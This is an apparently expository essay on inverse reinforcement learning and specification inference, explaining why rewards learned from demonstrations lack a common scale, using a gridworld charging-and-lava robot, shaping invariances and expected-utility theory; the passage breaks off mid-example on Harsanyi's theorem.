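# Inferring tasks from demonstrations when rewards share no common scale

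## Inferring a task from demonstrations: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. A computer program, the learner, receives the recorded behaviour and a model of the environment, and looks for a reward function that makes sense of the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to situations. Specification inference uses the same inputs but looks for a rule that classifies whole courses of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. IRL grew out of inverse optimal control, an older problem in engineering. A recent paper, *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, uses a language model to write the inferred reward function as code that a person can read.

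A recurring problem in the field is that numerical rewards learned from two tasks, two people or two environments may not share a unit, just as prices in yen and pounds do not. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described this as the lack of a "common currency".

### Why watch instead of writing the task down

Suppose someone wants a household robot to load the dishwasher the way they do. Written instructions quickly get complicated. Glasses go on the top rack unless they are too tall, nothing may block the spray arm, and the good knives stay out. If the robot works from a reward function, each of these rules also needs a number, and few people could say how many minutes of extra work they would accept to avoid chipping a glass. Loading the dishwasher a few times while the robot watches is much easier.

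Jeon, Milli and Dragan write in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that researchers turned to learning rewards from behaviour because the correct reward function is often hard to write by hand. Roy (2024) remarks in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers never face this problem because they work on benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds, and a poor choice can produce unwanted behaviour.

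An observer can also learn a specification, a formal test of whether a task was done correctly, which is simpler than a set of numerical rewards. Shah, Kamath and colleagues observe in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* that apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they can do it well. For example, a guest who would take twice as long to load the dishwasher can still see that a bowl is blocking the spray arm.

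### The two problems, side by side

Both problems use the same description of the world. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the tile a robot stands on. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The environment dynamics give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. A policy gives the probability of each action, which in general can depend on everything that has happened so far. A trace ξ is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trace that someone produced while performing the task.

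A reward function r gives each state a number. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator pursues a high discounted sum of these numbers along the trace:

R(ξ) = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also read it as meaning that the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.69, the value in the Berkeley group's examples, the chance of ending after each step is 31 per cent, and a reward five steps away keeps about 16 per cent of its weight.

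A specification φ is a set of acceptable traces, all of the same fixed length. Equivalently, it assigns a reward of 1 to a whole trace in the set and 0 to any other. The set does not rank its members, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. A ranking arises only when an agent has to act. A path along the edge of a lava field and a path well away from it may both be acceptable, but a robot that sometimes slips is less likely to succeed if it follows the edge.

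In the table below, the definition of IRL follows Vazquez-Chanlatte's doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022), and the definition of specification inference follows *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017).

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Specification inference |
|---|---|---|
| Given | States, actions and dynamics; a collection of demonstrations; a class of reward functions | States, actions and dynamics; a collection of demonstrations of equal length; a candidate class of specifications |
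| Assumption about the demonstrator | Pursues a high expected sum of rewards | Tries to satisfy one unknown specification |
| Wanted | A reward function from the class that explains the demonstrations | The specification from the class that is most probable, given the demonstrations and the dynamics |

Nobody marks the demonstrations as successes or failures. A demonstrator may fail, and the learner has to allow for that.

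Most of the difficulty is in defining what it means for a reward to "explain" the demonstrations. If it means that the demonstrations are optimal under the reward, too many rewards qualify. A reward that gives every state the same number makes all behaviour optimal. In a deterministic environment, a reward given only for the exact recorded traces also makes those traces optimal, but the learner can infer nothing about the task from it. Optimality is also too strict a standard, because people make mistakes, and a single one would rule out the reward they had in mind.

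### The noisy-choice model

The standard way out is to assume that the demonstrator favours high reward without always achieving it. In a deterministic environment the model gives each trace the probability

Pr(ξ) = exp(λ·R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(λ·R) over all possible traces and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte calls λ the rationality coefficient. Its effect is easiest to see in the ratio between two traces, from which Z drops out: if one trace earns one unit of reward more than another, it is exp(λ) times as probable. At λ = 0 the demonstrator ignores reward and all traces are equally likely. At λ = 1 the better trace is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, at λ = 3 about 20 times, and as λ grows without limit the demonstrator almost always picks a best trace. Since λ and the reward enter only as a product, the size of "one unit" already looks doubtful.

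The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, under which behaviour is predicted using the most random distribution consistent with the known statistics. Here the known statistic is the demonstrator's average reward, and the exponential distribution is the most random distribution over traces with that average. This is attractive for IRL because the learner assumes no regularities beyond those the data require.

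A demonstrator chooses actions, but chance in the environment also affects their outcomes. A learner that applied the formula directly would treat a lucky escape from the lava as the robot's choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore uses maximum causal entropy, a version in which the prediction of each action depends only on the states the agent has already seen.

The same model works for specification inference if each trace as a whole gets a reward of 1 when it is acceptable and 0 when it is not. In a deterministic environment, an acceptable trace is then exp(λ) times as probable as an unacceptable one.

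### A robot, a charger and some lava

The Berkeley papers repeatedly use the same small example. A robot moves around a grid one tile at a time, north, south, east or west, and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles are charging stations, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are for drying off. The grid has several charging stations, including one at the top left. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one, and if it steps on a blue tile, it must visit a brown tile before going to a yellow one.

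The details vary between publications. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's version, the robot has ten time steps to reach a charger and stay there, and with probability 1/32 it slips and moves left regardless of the move it attempted. One of their six demonstrations fails because the robot slips and never dries off.

Unlike the other two rules, the drying rule requires memory. Suppose two robots are on the same yellow tile, but one walked there over dry ground and the other came straight out of the water. If a state is just a position on the grid, a reward function that depends only on the state has to give both robots the same number, even though one has done the task and the other has broken a rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history that a learner would need: whether the robot is wet now, and whether it has ever charged while wet. The second bit is necessary because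 a robot that charges while wet has still failed if it dries off afterwards.

Adding those two bits to the state would fix the reward function, and this is a small change for someone who already knows the rule. A learner doesn't know it, so it has to consider candidates that each depend on the past in a different way. Storing the entire history would be safe, but it quickly becomes unmanageable, since four possible moves over ten steps give more than a million sequences. Specifications partly avoid this problem because they apply to whole traces from the start, though a program that searches among them still has to handle the number of possible histories.

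### Where the phrase "common currency" comes from

In the project poster *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ask how a person and a machine that solve problems together should represent their shared task. They want a format that is composable, resilient to changes in the environment, learnable and communicable. In a single bullet, they write that reward functions are the typical choice but have problems, and they give "no 'common currency'" as the example without arguing for it. The poster is undated but cites two papers from 2018. Its award number belongs to VeHICaL, a project on semi-autonomous systems that ran from 2016 to 2021 and was funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to the project's web page, *CPS* (Seshia, 2018). Project slides by Seshia (2018) are just as brief on the advantages of Boolean (pass-or-fail)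 specifications.

The paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gives the reasoning without using the phrase, and Vazquez-Chanlatte repeats most of it in the thesis. They make three complaints about rewards. The first is the memory problem. The second is that there is no known principled way to combine many kinds of reward, even when a task such as the gridworld one divides naturally into parts that one would like to learn separately. The obvious approach, a weighted sum, can produce "wildly different behaviors", depending on the relative scales of the rewards and on the discount rate. People are also bad at foreseeing what a reward will lead to, so they cannot be relied on to catch a bad combination by eye. The third complaint is that rewards are brittle, so a small change in the environment can make a reward that worked send the robot into the lava.

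Of these complaints, only the one about composition concerns a common unit for rewards, and that complaint is about both relative scale and the discount rate. Only relative scale is a matter of units. Even when two rewards are in the same unit, changing how heavily the planner discounts the future can change its behaviour.

### Three comparisons that need separating

"Common currency" can stand for three different comparisons, and a remedy for one of them need not help with the others.

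A learner may want to know which of several explanations of the same demonstrations is more probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compare candidates for the six demonstrations in their gridworld by scoring each one's log likelihood relative to a specification that accepts every trace, which therefore scores 0. The specification with the charging and drying-off rules but not the lava rule scores 15, and the one with all three rules scores 27. The logarithms are natural, so the demonstrations are exp(12), or roughly 160,000, times as probable under the full task as under the version without the lava rule. Probability provides a shared unit here because every candidate has to account for the same traces in the same environment. But the 12-unit difference measures how strongly the demonstrations favour including the lava rule, not how bad it would be to touch lava. A rule about something trivial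 could have the same lead if the demonstrator's behaviour gave equally strong evidence for it.

A robot with more than one task needs to know how much each task matters relative to the others. Suppose a learner concludes from one person's demonstrations that a charging tile is worth 10, and from another person's that a lava tile is worth −5. If the only way to a charger crosses one lava tile, the total reward for the trip is +5, ignoring discounting, and the robot goes. But the learner could just as well have inferred −50 for lava, since a robot whose only task is to avoid lava would behave the same way with either value. The total would then be −40, and the robot would stay where it is. The demonstrations don't determine the relative scale of the two rewards, because neither person had to choose between charging and avoiding lava. Ranking explanations of the demonstrations by probability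 doesn't determine it either.

Even with one person, one task and one reward function, the reward may not mean the same thing in the next environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove the top-left charging tile from their grid, and the reward and discount factor that had kept the robot safe now favour a route through lava. An exchange rate between tasks would not help, because no rewards are being added together. The problem can also arise without a physical change. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that two agents may model time at different resolutions, which alters the relative weight of behaviours. If a programmer cuts each time step in half and leaves γ at 0.69, a charger that was five steps away is now ten steps away, and its weight drops from about 16 per cent to about 2. A specification such as "reach yellow, never touch red" classifies the robot's routes the same way in both models,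 provided that they describe what the robot observes in the same vocabulary, though it may be much harder to satisfy in one model than in the other.

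## Why demonstrations do not fix a scale for reward

A learner that sees only behaviour cannot tell apart two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, however many demonstrations it collects. If every reward were a hundred times larger, a demonstrator who never makes mistakes would behave in the same way, so their demonstrations do not reveal the scale of the reward. A demonstrator who chooses noisily would make fewer mistakes, but the learner can use that only if it knows how prone to mistakes the demonstrator was to begin with.

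### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

The simplest such change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

r′(s) = c·r(s)

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies each trace's total by c, so the best trace stays the best. A robot that earns 10 for charging and loses 5 for touching lava takes the same routes as one that earns 1,000 and loses 500.

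One can also add a constant k to the reward at every step:

r′(s) = r(s) + k

Adding a constant k to the reward of every step is harmless as long as the robot's behaviour does not affect how long an episode lasts. If the steps go on indefinitely, every trace gains k/(1 − γ), or about 3.2k at γ = 0.69, so the ranking of traces does not change. But suppose that reaching a charger ends the episode and each step before then has a reward of −1. The robot does best by reaching a charger as soon as possible. If 2 is added to the reward of every step, each step has a reward of 1, and the robot does best by never charging. Discounting does not cause this problem, even if it is read as a chance that the episode ends at random, because the robot's actions do not affect that chance.

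Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and pay the robot for changes in potential:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, so the reward now depends on a move and not just on a tile. If the potential is higher near a charger, the robot earns a bonus for approaching one and pays for walking away. Over a whole trace, the payments cancel except for the one at the start:

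[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All traces from the same starting state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the 1999 paper with the proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They require the potential to be 0 in any state that ends the episode, since otherwise the final state's potential would not cancel out. This is also why adding a constant k to the reward at every step can do harm when episodes end. It is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state, including the final one, where the potential must be 0, so the condition fails unless k is 0.

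Rewards that depend on the next state can change in one more way without affecting expected totals. Suppose the robot slips with probability 1/32. Raising the reward for a slip by 31 and lowering the reward for the intended outcome by 1 leaves the average reward for that move unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution.

If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the learner can rule out even less. Skalse and colleagues show that optimal behaviour leaves open every change for which there are numbers Ψ(s) with

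E[r′(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. One can think of Ψ(s) as the new value of being in state s. Anyone constructing an alternative reward may pick these values freely, set the rewards of the best actions so that they just achieve them, and make all other actions worse by any amount. This is why a robot that stays out of lava gives no sign of whether lava costs 5 or 50. The result assumes that the learner sees which actions are optimal in every state. With recorded traces it sees only the states that the demonstrator visits, and the rewards elsewhere are freer still.

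The table sets out which of these changes leave behaviour the same for each kind of demonstrator.

| Change to the reward | Perfectly optimal demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator, λ known | Noisy demonstrator, λ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling by c | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | Same behaviour, if λ is divided by c |
| Added constant, when behaviour cannot alter the episode's length | Same | Same | Same |
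| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution between chance outcomes of a move | Same | Same | Same |
| Making inferior actions better or worse while the best stay best | Same | Different in general | Different in general |

### What mistakes add

A noisy demonstrator gives the learner more information, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner knows λ, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. This holds for both the maximum causal entropy model and the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the demonstrator judges each action as if all later actions would be optimal.

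Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that could lie behind one noisy policy. They use the letter λ for the weight that the demonstrator puts on randomness, which is the reciprocal of the rationality coefficient. In terms of the rationality coefficient, the formula is

r(s, a) = (1/λ)·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

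where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and v is any function that gives each state a number. Each choice of v yields exactly one reward, and all of these rewards lead to the same policy. The terms with v are potential-based shaping with the sign reversed.

Counting shows why this freedom must exist. On a grid of 64 tiles with four possible moves, a reward for each move on each tile consists of 256 numbers. The demonstrator's probabilities for the four moves add up to 1, so each tile supplies only three independent numbers, or 192 in all. That leaves 64 numbers undetermined, one for each tile, and these are the values of v. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to continuous states and actions, where demonstrations still determine the reward only up to shaping and changes in situations that occur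 with probability zero.

A learner that considers only rewards for being on a tile excludes most of the shaped versions, since a shaped reward generally also depends on the move. It does not exclude the scaled versions.

In the formula, the demonstrations supply π, and the factor 1/λ sets the scale by converting the logarithm of π into units of reward. If a learner assumes a λ half as large, the first term doubles. Since v is arbitrary, the learner can double it too, which doubles the whole reward. With the halved λ, this reward predicts exactly the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known, which lets them recover a reward up to an added constant from its effects in two sufficiently different environments. They note that comparable work on demonstrators without noise recovers the reward only up to a constant and a scale.

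A less reliable demonstrator can be more informative, and Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare traces instead of demonstrating a task. Ranking gambles over traces without error does not determine the reward's scale, but comparing traces with a known amount of noise does, because how often people get a comparison wrong is evidence of how close the two traces are in value. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

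### High stakes or careful choices

The formula for a single choice between two options shows the same confounding without any of the machinery. Under the noisy-choice model,

ln(Pr(A) / Pr(B)) = λ·(r(A) − r(B))

The data provide the left-hand side. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the stake, the amount the demonstrator loses by picking the worse option. The learner obtains only the product of λ and the stake, and cannot separate the two however many times it observes this choice.

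Suppose the demonstrator picks the better option 80 per cent of the time in task 1 and 95 per cent of the time in task 2. The products of λ and the stake are then ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(95/5) = 2.94. If λ is the same in both tasks, the stake in task 2 is 2.1 times the stake in task 1. If λ is three times larger in task 2, the stake there is only 0.71 times the stake in task 1. Both accounts predict the same 80 and 95 per cent, so these percentages can't show whether the demonstrator was more careful in task 2 because more depended on it or found the better option easier to pick.

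This ambiguity is harmless within a single task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that use the wrong model of the demonstrator. They find that an error in the noise parameter only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, so the reward still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where it was learned. In both of the noisy models they study, this is the only kind of error that never changes the ranking. Errors in the assumed discount factor, for example, can change it.

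The theorem allows the error in the noise parameter to depend in any way on the true reward. This makes the guarantee stronger for a single task, but it also means that the learned rewards for two tasks may be off by different factors. Checking only whether policies are ranked correctly within each task would never reveal this mismatch, which can distort how much each task counts when the two rewards are added.

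The stakes are even harder to estimate from real data. If the 95 per cent in task 2 came from 19 correct choices out of 20, one more mistake would reduce the estimated product by a quarter, from 2.94 to 2.20. If the demonstrator had made no mistakes, the estimate would be infinite. Estimates of the stakes are least precise when people do a task almost perfectly, and such people are usually the ones asked to demonstrate it.

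### From unknown scales to undetermined combinations

Written out, the argument behind the complaint that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make about weighted sums of rewards has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Demonstrations of separate tasks fix the reward for each task only up to a positive factor.
2. The best behaviour for the sum of two rewards depends on their relative scale.
3. So demonstrations of separate tasks do not determine the best behaviour for the two tasks together.

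The invariances above support premise 1 for optimal demonstrators and for noisy ones whose λ is unknown. For optimal demonstrators, the premise overstates what the learner knows, because the learner does not even know the reward up to a factor. Suppose that A is the best option in task 1, B is the best in task 2, and C is nearly as good as the best option in each. Optimal demonstrators never choose C in either task, so the learner cannot tell that C is a good compromise. It could not find the compromise even if it knew the exchange rate between the most valuable outcomes of the two tasks.

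Premise 2 needs a qualification. Let J₁(X) be the expected total of the first reward when the robot behaves in way X, and J₂(X) the expected total of the second. If the learner has recovered a·r₁ and b·r₂, with a and b unknown and positive, the sum favours X over Y when

a·[J₁(X) − J₁(Y)] > b·[J₂(Y) − J₂(X)]

If X is better than Y on both rewards, the left side is positive and the right side is negative, so the inequality holds for all values of a and b. A robot can therefore add the two rewards without knowing their scale if one way of behaving is best for both tasks. Relative scale matters when the tasks conflict. When the robot has to choose between the better option for task 1 and the better option for task 2, it should choose the one for task 2 if λ was the same in both tasks, and the one for task 1 if λ was three times larger in task 2.

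Shaping does not cause this problem. If both rewards use the same discount factor and the same model of the environment, adding their shaping terms with weights a and b gives another shaping term, with potential a·Φ₁ + b·Φ₂, which leaves the robot's best behaviour unchanged. Each task can therefore be explained by any of many rewards that differ only in shaping without affecting the combination, as long as their scales agree.

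The argument is valid with the qualification about conflict. Its practical importance depends on how often a learner has to rely on separate demonstrations and an unknown λ, and there are objections on both points.

### When λ is shared

One objection is that λ is not always unknown. If the same person demonstrates both tasks on the same afternoon, the learner may reasonably assume that they are equally consistent in both. It could then compare 1.39 with 2.94 and conclude that more was at stake in task 2. This conclusion holds as long as λ in task 2 is less than 2.1 times λ in task 1, so a rough bound on the ratio can be enough.

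The objection is weak because λ stands for everything that makes choices more or less consistent, including skill, attention, time pressure and how easy it is to tell the options apart. Someone may pick the right dishwasher rack 80 per cent of the time because the racks look alike, and the right washing programme 95 per cent of the time because the buttons have labels. This does not mean that they care twice as much about the programme. One could try to measure λ directly by offering the person choices with known stakes, such as small sums of money, but one would have to assume that people are as consistent about dishwashers as about money.

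Assuming an equal λ for two demonstrators also skews the sum of their inferred rewards toward the more careful one. That person makes fewer mistakes, so the learner infers that they have more at stake.

Researchers can easily assume a value for λ without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect set it to 1. Each learned reward is then measured in units of the noise in its own demonstrations, so the rewards only appear to share a unit. Rescaling each reward afterwards by a fixed rule (normalisation) would also give the numbers a common form, but the scale would come from the choice of rule.

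A learner also cannot estimate both λ and the reward from the same demonstrations, because only their product affects the data. The problem is worse if the learner tries to learn the whole relation between rewards and behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite 2018 impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, according to which a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation will always find degenerate ones among the candidates.

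### When demonstrations contain trade-offs

Another objection is that people sometimes show how they weigh one goal against another. Suppose the demonstrator from the earlier example has to choose between getting the better option in task 1 and getting the better option in task 2. If the stake in task 2 is 2.1 times the stake in task 1 and λ is the same throughout, they will choose task 2 about 83 per cent of the time. If the stake in task 2 is smaller, they will choose task 2 less than half the time. The task they choose more often is therefore the one with the larger stake, assuming only that λ is positive.

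To learn the ratio as well, one can vary one side of the choice until the demonstrator picks each option equally often. The left-hand side of the choice formula is then ln(1) = 0, so the two options are worth the same, again for any positive λ. If a demonstrator who maximises expected reward is indifferent between the better option in task 1 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of the better option in task 2, the stake in task 2 is twice as large.

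This objection succeeds, but it doesn't refute the argument, because it drops the assumption that the tasks were demonstrated separately. Demonstrations that show trade-offs between tasks also require somebody to have anticipated that the tasks would be combined. The people who recorded the demonstrations may have worked on different projects. If one person demonstrated charging and another demonstrated avoiding lava, there may be nobody whose choices between the two would be the right ones to record. Methods that learn several tasks together can use trade-offs only where the demonstrations contain them.

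A perfectly optimal demonstrator is less helpful here because each trade-off yields only an inequality, for example that avoiding lava is worth at least a detour of a certain length. Narrowing down the ratio takes many such choices, with detours of different lengths.

### Comparing degrees of fit

If demonstrations do not single out one reward, a learner might instead give every candidate reward a score for how well it fits. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, propose such a score. Earlier work had divided rewards into those that make the demonstrator's policy optimal and those that do not. The authors replace this yes-or-no test with a number, which they call the (non)compatibility of a reward r:

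C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r)

Here J*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve under r, and J^E(r) is the expected total reward of the demonstrator's policy under r. The score is how much reward the demonstrator would give up if r were their true reward. A score of 0 means that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal under r.

In their example, a diner can eat a muffin, a cake or an unpleasant vegetable soup. Her true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so she always eats the muffin. The table lists three mistaken guesses about her tastes and the score of each.

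| Guess | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, the others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A yes-or-no test would reject all three guesses. The score distinguishes the nearly correct guess from the one that reverses the diner's tastes, but not from the one that wrongly rates soup above cake. Lazzati and colleagues defend this by arguing that a diner who always eats the muffin provides no evidence about cake or soup, and they list it among the limits of any method based on such demonstrations.

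The score is sensitive to scale because it is a difference between two totals in the units of r. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies both totals by c, so C(c·r) = c·C(r). For example, dividing the rewards in the guess that scored 2 by 1,000 gives −0.001 for the muffin and the cake and 0.001 for the soup. The guess's score falls to 0.002, so it now appears to fit five times better than the nearly correct guess, although it still puts soup first. A reward of 0 for everything gets a perfect score of 0. Lazzati and colleagues consider only rewards between −1 and 1, which limits how large scores can get but still allows rewards to be shrunk.

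The same problem affects the rule of accepting every reward whose score does not exceed a threshold. For any threshold above 0, a reward that fails the test will pass if it is scaled down enough. The threshold is meaningful if all the candidates are already on the same scale, for instance because an engineer has specified each of them in minutes of delay. A ratio of the two totals would cancel the factor c, but adding a constant to the reward would change the ratio, and a constant can be just as irrelevant to behaviour.

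### Why the robot walked through lava

The best-known example in the Berkeley papers looks like another consequence of the missing scale. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and the drying tiles from their grid and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for charging while avoiding lava. The reward depended on whether a tile was yellow, whether it was red and whether the robot was wet. With this reward, the robot stayed out of the lava until they removed the top-left charger. A safe route to another charger still existed, but it was no longer the best route under the learned reward.

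Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that charging earns 10 once and touching lava costs 4. One charger is three steps away on a safe path. Another is only two steps away, but the first of these steps lands on lava. A third is eight steps away on a safe path. At γ = 0.69 the totals are:

- safe charger, three steps away: 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29
- charger behind the lava: 10 × 0.69² − 4 × 0.69 = 2.00
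- safe charger, eight steps away: 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51

The robot goes to the nearby safe charger. If that charger is removed, the best available route goes through lava. With the charger in place, any penalty above 2.1 keeps the robot out of the lava, but without it the penalty has to be above 6.2.

The short horizon contributes to this. At γ = 0.69 an episode lasts about three steps on average, so a charger eight steps away is worth very little. The introduction to Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis mistakenly gives the probability of ending after each step as 0.69. A footnote in a later chapter gives the correct figure, 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

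This example has one reward function, learned from one set of demonstrations, with a trade-off between features that suited one layout. A common scale would have made no difference, because the example does not combine rewards from different tasks or people. If all the rewards were multiplied by 100, the robot would take the same route in each layout, including the route through lava.

The trade-off failed in the second layout because the first had hardly tested it. A demonstrator who always goes to the nearby safe charger shows that touching lava is worse than walking one extra step, which fits a penalty of 4 as well as one of 400. Noise in the demonstrations may not help much either. In a deterministic grid, if no demonstration touches lava, the likelihood of the demonstrations keeps rising as the penalty grows. The size of the learned penalty then depends on when the fitting procedure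 stops, or on how strongly it discourages large values.

The task also does not fit the kind of reward that the learner was looking for. The demonstrators were following a rule that prohibited lava, but a weighted sum of features has to give lava a numerical penalty. If the penalty really were 4, crossing the lava in the second layout would be the right decision. It counts as a failure only because the reader knows the rule. A specification can prohibit lava without assigning it a penalty.

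Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor could have prevented the failure. In the invented example, γ = 0.95 is enough, because it makes the safe charger eight steps away worth 6.6 and the route through lava worth 5.2. But they object that tuning the discount factor by hand for each new environment would defeat the purpose of learning the task automatically.

Changing the discount factor after the reward has been learned carries a further risk. Suppose a learner has recovered a reward that includes a shaping term, which had no effect at the original discount factor γ₁. If the robot then plans with a different factor γ₂, the payments no longer cancel, and each visit to a state s after the start brings an extra reward of

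(γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s) / γ₂

before discounting. Since the potential can be any number, this can be large even when the two factors are close. At γ₁ = 0.69 and γ₂ = 0.70, a tile with a potential of −1,000 would bring an extra 14 per visit, more than a charger. Skalse and Abate prove that data which leave shaping open can never guarantee the correct optimal policies at another discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect. On the distance measure that they use, a learned reward that fits the original data perfectly can be as far from the true one as any reward can be.

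They obtain a similar result for changes in the dynamics, even when the dynamics differ in only one state. That result applies to rewards that may depend on where each move ends. The Berkeley group's reward depended only on a few features of the current state, which left much less room for such hidden differences, but removing a single charger still sent the robot through the lava.

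## What a shared scale for reward would have to supply

A scale for a single reward needs a zero and a unit, as a temperature scale does. Rewards for two tasks or two people must also share the same unit, or a point for one will not be worth a point for the other. The unit should stay the same when the options or the environment change. Otherwise a blocked corridor could alter the weight the robot gives each task.

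The zero point matters least, since adding the same number to every option's score doesn't change which option is best. The robot needs a zero point only for special purposes, such as deciding which of two people is worse off, or multiplying scores instead of adding them.

The unit matters as soon as goals conflict. Suppose a robot has two goals and must choose one of four options, which score as follows:

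| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let k be the number of goal-2 points that one goal-1 point is worth. The totals are then k for A, 0.1k + 1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. B beats C and D at any positive k, and A beats B if k is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The robot therefore needs to determine only whether k is above or below 1.11, not its exact value.

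### What choices between gambles reveal

In economics, a utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain utilities from choices under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give these the utilities 1 and 0. We then find a gamble between a banana and a coconut that Ann considers exactly as good as getting a strawberry for certain. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of a banana, a strawberry has utility 0.7. If the gamble she considers as good as an apple has a 40 per cent chance of a banana, an apple has utility 0.4.

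We can also use these numbers to predict how Ann values other gambles, such as a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. Since she is indifferent between each fruit and its matching gamble, we can replace each fruit with its gamble, which gives her a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The utility of the coin toss is therefore the average of the two fruits' utilities.

The argument assumes that Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She can compare any two gambles, and she never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mixing the same third gamble into two others in the same proportion does not change which of them she prefers. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

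The endpoints 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If a banana gets 100 and a coconut 20, the same answers put a strawberry at 0.7 × 80 + 20 = 76 and an apple at 52. In general, one may replace every utility u by

u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0

No other change keeps the utility of every gamble equal to the average utility of its outcomes, because Ann's answers determine all the other numbers once the endpoints are set. Choices under risk therefore determine everything about a utility scale except its zero and its unit. This includes the ratios between differences, so on both scales the step from an apple to a strawberry is as large as the step from a strawberry to a banana.

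Optimal demonstrations don't determine the size of the lava penalty, but one person's ranking of gambles involving both charging and lava would. If Ann ranks only gambles about charging and Bob ranks only gambles about lava, their utilities still have separate units.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave a reason for combining people's utilities by a weighted sum. His theorem concerns a planner who ranks gambles on behalf of several people. Both the planner and the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The planner also respects unanimity, so a gamble that is at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for someone. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the result as

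v₀(p) = w₁·v₁(p) + … + wₙ·vₙ(p) + c

where v₀(p) is the planner's utility for the gamble p, v₁ to vₙ are the people's utilities, the weights w are positive and c is a constant. For given utility functions the weights are unique, provided that for each person there are two gambles between which only that person has a preference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum for two people. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both put bananas first and coconuts last. On the planner's scale, a banana for each of them is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. Let x be the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, and compare two coin tosses:

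- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

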